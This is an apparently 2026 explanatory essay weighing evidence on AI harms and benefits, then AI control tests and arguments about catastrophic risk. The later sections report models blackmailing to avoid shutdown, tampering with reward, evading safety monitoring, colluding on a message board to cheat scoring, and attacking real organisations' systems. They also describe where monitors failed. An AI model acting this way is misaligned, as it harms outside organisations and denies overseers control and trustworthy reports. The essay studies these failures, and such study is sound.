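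Averages can also hide rare but terrible outcomes. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The company denies responsibility. A survey of 16,000 people could easily miss such harm because it may be too rare to change the average.

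### False content in politics

Political campaigns spent over 3,000 times as much on AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Political ads made with AI are not necessarily false. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from a substitute for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it. This is good evidence that voters often see AI-made material without being told. There is no comparable figure for how many voters believed something false or voted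 differently as a result.

There are reasons to doubt that fake videos change many votes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive. In the rest, someone could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Campaigns have long been able to mislead people by cutting a quotation in half, and voters who already dislike a candidate will believe less convincing fakes.

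Conversation may be a more effective way to mislead people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots set up to persuade them. The chatbots shifted opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This is causal evidence, but the situation was artificial because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to get voters to do the same.

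### Electricity and the neighbours of data centers

Cause and effect are easier to establish for data centers, because their electricity use is metered. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, considerably more than the whole of Britain, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). AI accounts for only part of this, since data centers are also used for streaming films, storing photographs and processing bank payments, but the International Energy Agency expects AI to account for most of the growth up to 2030.

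People who live near data centers mostly worry about local effects, and opponents in the November 2026 ballots complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The most direct measurement of the effect on bills comes from PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern United States and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations in advance to be available, and consumers eventually bear the cost. In June 2025 the market's independent monitor recalculated the latest auction without data centers and found that their existing and expected demand accounted for $9.3 billion of the total of about $14.7 billion.

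This is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which no one has for fraud or elections. However, it depends on a model of the market, and some of the expected demand came from unfinished data centers.

The result doesn't apply everywhere. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help pay for them. Both findings can be true if data centers lower other people's bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it is short. Whether residents are right to fear higher bills may therefore depend on which state they live in.

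### What incident databases count

Several organisations try to collect reports of AI harms of all kinds in one place. The best known collection, the AI Incident Database, covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors check it and group it with other reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news from around the world.

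Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. More people were using AI and journalists were writing more about it, so the increase doesn't show that AI became 56% more dangerous. The database also counts a death and an embarrassing answer from a shop's chatbot as one incident each.

Such a collection misses many harms. The FBI received about a hundred times as many AI-related complaints in 2025 as the database recorded incidents worldwide in 2024, and hardly any of those complaints would have made the news. Reporters cover a harm when it is new, so a type of fraud could disappear from the database as it became common.

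Calculating a rate of harm requires a complete count of harms and a measure of how much people used the technology. Road safety agencies have roughly that in crashes and miles driven, but nobody has an equivalent for chatbots. Databases of recorded harms are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory, and they give engineers and regulators examples to study.

### Measured benefits

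Some of the best evidence about AI shows a benefit, in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

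Because the women were randomly assigned, the better detection was almost certainly due to AI rather than to differences between the groups. It is less clear whether AI saves lives. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could have been due to chance.

Waymo's driverless cars had an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But the analysis is Waymo's own, and the company chooses where its cars drive. It has to compare them with human drivers on similar roads, and a different comparison group would change the percentage, though probably not enough to remove a gap this big. A low average crash rate also doesn't rule out new kinds of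 failure. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Each of these systems does one specialised job. The public argument centres on general-purpose models, and one of the better measurements of their effects is of productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant at different times for different people. Those who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved the most. Yet employers in occupations exposed to AI now seem to be hiring fewer inexperienced workers.

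Any judgement about AI as a whole should include benefits like these, but they don't cancel the harms. The women whose cancer is found early are unlikely to be the same people as the pensioners who lose their savings to fraudsters, and better mammograms are no reason to tolerate fraud that uses cloned voices.

### Which concerns have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the five concerns by how well the evidence shows that AI is causing harm now. Ranking them by how serious the harm is would give a different order.

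| Rank | Concern | What researchers have measured | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity and local costs | Metered consumption, and the added cost on one large grid | AI's share of it, and the effect on bills elsewhere |
| 2 | Fraud and cybercrime | $893 million in American losses that mention AI | How much of this would have happened anyway, and how much nobody noticed |
| 3 | Jobs | A 19% gap for young Americans in exposed occupations | How much of the gap AI caused |
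| 4 | Companions for the young | More loneliness among users, and a small effect of AI use in general | Whether companionship itself causes loneliness, and how common severe harm is |
| 5 | False content in politics | Many AI-made ads, most of them unlabelled | Whether they changed any result |

Fraud ranks above jobs because criminals certainly use AI to steal, even though the amount they steal is uncertain. The jobs gap has been carefully measured, but its cause is open to dispute.

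Public concern exceeds the evidence most on elections, if the fear is that fake videos are already deciding them. It also exceeds the evidence on jobs when people speak as if mass unemployment had begun. Most Americans see a high risk that many jobs will disappear, and they may turn out to be right, but payroll records up to June 2026 show no such loss across the economy. Researchers have not yet confirmed or ruled out the harm that the public fears from AI companions.

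Public concern probably lags behind harms that nobody can see happening. A company that stops recruiting juniors makes no announcement and dismisses nobody, and the graduates who apply elsewhere can't know that AI was a factor. People who ask ChatGPT a question they would once have asked a colleague are also unlikely to notice a loss. Public concern about fraud is ahead of the statistics, because the FBI first counted AI complaints separately for 2025, several years after criminals began cloning voices.

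## Tests on AI models and what they show about control

Losing control of AI would differ from most harms recorded so far because the system would be doing something its developers had tried to prevent. Researchers study this possibility mainly by testing models, and in 2026 some of those tests got out of control.

### What a controlled test can show

In a controlled test, researchers place a model in a situation they designed, run it many times and count how often it does something harmful. Then they change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions or a batch of training data, and run it again. If the count differs, the change probably caused the difference. The situation is usually fictional. In a 2025 Anthropic study, for example, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

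Researchers also create misaligned models on purpose, to study how misalignment arises and test remedies. This is called "model organisms" research, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains, after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. A test on a current model can show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible, what makes it more common and whether a remedy works. It cannot give the probability that a far more capable system would misbehave in the same way, because that system might understand its instructions better and behave better, or it might recognise tests and behave well only in them.

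### Training that rewards cheating

During training, developers reward a model for passing checks, which it can often pass without doing the work. For example, a programming agent might look up the answer on a public website. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a minor problem if the model learns only that one trick, but the model may learn something broader, such as doing whatever raises its score.

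Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks from the company's real training that earlier models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then tested it in simulations where another AI model made up the responses of every computer the trained model tried to reach. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

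The researchers ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's released models. None behaved as badly, so the training very probably caused the difference.

All 80 tasks in the experiment were open to cheating, though. When Anthropic reviewed its normal training tasks in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those were only broken or wrongly set up. So the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few bad tasks do among many good ones. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating is the only cause of misalignment.

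Evidence from a real training run suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a run that contributed to one of its research models, and that the training reinforced them. That model later attacked another company.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

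Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need training in some situations to improve its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training do this. They used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and three fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

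| What the researchers added to the training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they hardly resemble the test. In these examples, a person faces a dilemma and the AI only discusses it, while in the test the AI has to act. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the best examples modelled on the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice examples also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour.

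Training a model directly on situations like those in a test can make it look safer than it is, because its test results may no longer reflect how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the models that followed it.

Some researchers had become more optimistic before this study. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that models improve gradually, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.

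Anthropic was more cautious later in the year, after its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. It found signs that more alignment training reduces one kind of faulty reasoning seen in those attacks, but it called the work "unsettled science". It also wrote that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify reliably in pre-release tests.

That caution still applies even though the advice examples worked, because their success depended on details that would have been hard to guess. The researchers made the examples by having Claude draft a reply and then rewrite it to fit the company's written principles. When they left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour went from about 1% back up to 19%. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different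 values, depending on documents they had trained on beforehand. Developers can evidently produce good behaviour that carries over, but they can't yet do so reliably, and they find out whether they have succeeded mostly by running more tests.

### The incidents of July 2026

AI companies test their models' hacking ability before release to learn what safeguards the models need. They give a model a target to attack inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in such tests had reached the internet and compromised other organisations' real systems.

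At OpenAI, the agents attacked parts of the company's own network and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. They tried to hide their cheating from that system but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

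OpenAI blames the incident on reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another had doubts about running unauthorised code, but carried on after an agent with no authority to approve anything posted "GO". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, CyberScoop reports, concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

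Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

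After a deeper investigation, Anthropic revised its assessment and wrote that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as coming from real systems only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

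The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention the possibility of real harm, but did not make it significantly less likely to continue. Telling the model outright that it was on the public internet did stop the original attack. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to control agents that work unsupervised for many hours.

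### What the companies changed

Both companies paused some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

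Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they take effect. It also asked outside testers to state exactly what a model may attack and to check that each task can be solved.

These fixes are sensible, but both companies had been slow to notice the problem. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would have caught its incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument, since developers can learn from a failure only once they know about it.

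Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI found that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking system did catch the behaviour.

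### Artificial tests and borrowed stories

Critics object that these experiments are contrived because researchers invent a company, give the model a tempting way to misbehave, and then report that it did. The companies partly agree, and Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment. In a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic used simulations closer to ordinary work, in which models from several developers altered records or hid changes to code. But the researchers had searched widely for such cases, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in actual offices.

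The objection therefore rules out treating the percentages as real-world rates. A model that misbehaves in 22% of fictional dilemmas will not do so in 22% of its real jobs. The objection is weaker against comparisons between two versions of a model, because both face the same artificial test. Artificial tests can also miss real dangers. Before July, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution, so its pre-release testing did not show how Mythos 5 would behave in one.

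A related objection is that a blackmailing model is only imitating the many stories in which an AI turns on its makers. Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence for this. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests it was playing a character. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which concerned blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. So the blackmail results are poor evidence that current models have a drive to survive.

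The tests are still evidence about control, because an agent with access to a company's email can do the same damage whether or not it is imitating a story. If stories are part of the cause, better stories may be part of the remedy. Stories don't explain what happened in July very well. Some of OpenAI's agents did call themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", which sounds like science fiction, but the agents were mostly cheating on a test, and OpenAI had measured that habit growing during training.

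### Whether July was only bad engineering

One view is that the July incidents happened simply because someone left an internet connection open and a program with orders to attack things did so. Anthropic took much the same view at first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later withdrew that description.

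Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its incidents. The models also lacked their usual protections. OpenAI found that the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce its model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the risk from a chatbot used at home.

But an open connection cannot explain all of them. OpenAI's sandbox was closed, and its agents got out through previously unknown flaws. In a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took actions they had not authorised. In Anthropic's own incidents, the mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued after so much evidence that they were real. When Anthropic simulated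 that situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside the simulation.

The best-supported finding is that rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in ways that go well beyond the original cheating. Anthropic produced this effect on purpose, and OpenAI saw cheating grow in ordinary training before its agents attacked a real company. There is also good evidence that agents sometimes cross clear boundaries to finish a task.

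None of this shows an AI system pursuing a long-term plan of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents and no attempts to escape oversight. OpenAI's case is less clear, because some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Theorists have long predicted that systems with quite different goals will tend to seek power, and this is a small-scale example, but these agents were still trying to pass a test.

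### How official assessments grade the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities might go undetected before release.

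That assessment predates the July incidents, and OpenAI has since written that today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition excludes a case like this one, where OpenAI shut its agents down soon after discovering what they were doing. The finding about loopholes has held up very well. In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

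The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research without prescribing policy. Like Bengio and colleagues, the panel reviews studies and does not test models itself, so both depend heavily on what AI companies disclose. Even METR and Redwood worked mainly from about 1,300 records covering a single week, under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the quality of its safeguards. Anthropic has promised METR wider access for Anthropic's own incidents, including records from outside the period in question and interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

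## The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI shut them down soon after it found out. Getting from an episode like that to a catastrophe for humanity takes a longer argument, about systems more capable than any in use today. Most versions of it depend on five premises:

1. AI will come to exceed humans at most tasks, including planning and research.
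2. Its builders cannot reliably give it the aims they intend.
3. A capable system with the wrong aims has reason to gain power, because power is useful for almost any aim.
4. Competition will lead people to deploy such systems anyway.
5. Warnings and defences will not be enough to stop them.

The usual illustration is an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains that people who expect disaster use the story to show that a machine could kill everyone without malice.

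### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided a similar argument into six steps. He estimated the chance that each would come true by 2070 if all the earlier ones did.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at important tasks and plans strategically | 65% | 65% |
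| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
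| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. On these numbers, people stay in charge in more than half of the cases in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage.

Modest changes to the steps' probabilities change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives just under 2%. Few people could say whether their own figure for such a step should be 40% or 50%, so the answer is a range at least that wide. The early steps also look more likely than they did in 2021. Raising the first two to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 9%. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by 2022.

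One objection is that splitting an outcome into many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 98%. If ten steps each deserve 98%, their combined probability is 82%, but a cautious person who gives each step 90% gets 35%. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Carlsmith's fifth estimate applies only to a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage, so the defences in that world have already failed at least once. A chain of steps also describes only one route to catastrophe and leaves out the others.

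An argument with many steps can also make its conclusion seem too likely if nobody multiplies the probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complaining that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and reason onwards, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Someone who finds every step plausible may feel that the conclusion must be too, although six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. Writing down a probability for each step guards against that mistake and shows where people disagree. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% may disagree only about how hard it is to give an AI the right aims.

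Some sceptics reject estimating the probability of catastrophe altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns that such estimates can seem more precise and empirical than their assumptions justify. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

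AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very fast progress, disputes this distinction. Nobody has a precise model of nuclear war either, and the middle half of forecasters on one prediction site put its chance before 2050 at between 16% and 40%. Facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could change those estimates, just as research could change the estimates for AI. The reply is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one because nuclear weapons exist and the United States has used them in war.

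### Whether intelligence is one quantity

On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs, and replied in writing six days later. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

He first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, so intelligence is not a single quantity running from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He adds that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what it can know.

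Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a future GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will surpass humans. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He adds that different mental abilities tend to go together in people, rats and primates, and also in AI models. One study of AI models found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores on any given test. He cites a joke paper from 2017 that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human because size isn't one quantity either. A snake can be longer than a person and much thinner, but a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any ordinary measure.

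Alexander has the stronger argument. The first premise requires only that AI outperform people at most tasks, which a machine could do with fifty unrelated abilities. The premise therefore doesn't depend on his evidence that the abilities are related. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers train each new model on more of nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the skills had little in common.

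Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger. Alexander's most impressive example of progress is the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematics requires only thinking and checking. An AI that designs a drug still has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could master biology or politics. However, the need for observation and experiment is a reason to expect slower progress in such fields, and it doesn't prevent AI from surpassing humans in them.

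A related complaint is about the step from intelligence to power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2015 that humans are powerful compared with other animals because of our intelligence, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on us. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without identifying which abilities would put a machine in our position. The argument needs an account of what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist.

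Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is another tool, the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They admit that in chess a person using AI can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think most real tasks are different, either because speed matters less or because chance limits how well anyone can do.

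To test this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, raises the similar possibility that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable, but sees no reason for the limit to fall exactly at current human performance. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but researchers later identified superforecasters and then found better ways to combine their answers.

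### Whether builders can give a system the right aims

In the paperclip story, the danger comes from a machine that takes its instructions too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would put such a machine in charge of anything. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with a factory.

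That is a good answer to the original story, which is less plausible now anyway because today's models usually understand what people mean by a request. Most people who worry about misalignment now worry that, because training rewards an approximation of what developers want, a system could understand its developers perfectly and still have learned to care about something different. If it also understood that it was being tested, it might behave well until it no longer had to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an important engineering problem. They expect better AI to help developers detect it, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which an employer cannot do with a dishonest employee.

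The experiments on current models partly support both views. Training on tasks that rewarded cheating made one model misbehave much more widely, while training on ethical advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in another. So the problem exists and developers can reduce it, but nobody has shown that the remedies would work on a system more capable than its makers.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI whose motives differ deeply from ours would be disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) disagrees, arguing that an AI with quite alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, an accountant may care nothing for a client's happiness and still file honest tax returns.

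If Carlsmith is right, developers don't have to reproduce human values in a machine, which makes their task much easier. But they still have to make it behave well in situations where a failure would be catastrophic. These are the hardest to test, because a capable model may be able to tell a simulated opportunity to seize power from a real one.

### Whether a capable system would seek power

Theorists call the third premise "instrumental convergence". An AI is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, keeps the goal from being changed, acquires resources and improves its own abilities. Systems with very different goals should therefore pursue many of the same things. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, finds this unsettling because it requires only that a system be competent at pursuing a goal.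 The system doesn't have to be conscious or want to dominate anyone.

Pinker thinks people who fear such machines are projecting human nature onto them. In an earlier essay, he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that evolution gave some humans a craving for dominance, but solving problems doesn't require one. This is a convincing reply to films in which robots resent their masters, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence. A charity that cares only about malaria still wants more money, even though it has no craving for dominance.

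A stronger objection is that how useful power is depends on the goal. An AI that has to book a train ticket by noon gains nothing from taking over a bank, and trying would probably make it miss the deadline. The premise applies mainly to systems that pursue large, open-ended aims over a long time. Arepo (2026), who claims no expertise in the field, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept is too vague to have made meaningful predictions and, on the most charitable reading, predicts AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also criticises how people have applied it to the Hugging Face attack, in which some of the agents collected passwords but were still trying to pass a test.

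So instrumental convergence describes chatbots poorly, but it is a better description of the agents companies are trying to build. Companies want agents that can handle long, ambitious tasks, because one that can run a business for a year is worth far more than one that can book a ticket. The longer and more ambitious the task, the more often extra money, computing power or access will help.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference whether a machine "wants" anything. The chess program Stockfish will beat you either way, and whether it wants to win is, they write, "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that much of their argument makes sense only if AI has real intentions, and that whether AI has them affects what we should predict. Stockfish is an awkward example for both sides because it plays superbly without any sign of desire,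 but has never resisted being switched off, although resisting would save it from losing. It represents nothing beyond the chessboard, whereas an agent with access to a company's computers can also represent the off switch. For prediction, it may therefore matter less whether a system is conscious than how much of the world it takes into account.

### How quickly capability becomes influence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They mainly argue that this will change the world slowly, over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Electricity is their best example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around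 production lines.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. It reports that, of about 50 systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, worked well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One flaw was that it treated a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a clue, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

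The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for hospitals to approve it, and in one survey 76% said they used it for clinical decisions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

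Those survey figures show that people are quick to consult AI, but they show little about how soon people will hand decisions over to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is using AI for something serious but is still making the decision. Use can also be widespread but light. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

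The better reply is that slow adoption by hospitals may not matter, because the important users in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own model for research as soon as the model exists, and if this produces much better models, those could help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think automation of AI research will increase gradually, without a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to the essay, similarly argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology.

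The two sides also disagree about how fast an AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because mistakes in traffic can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades, and AI just needs to learn more from each example. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected that students turn the handlebars correctly without being told how, even though the movement is counterintuitive. People may start with abilities that evolution took millions of years to produce, and it is unclear how easily developers could give a machine the equivalent.

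### Racing and restraint

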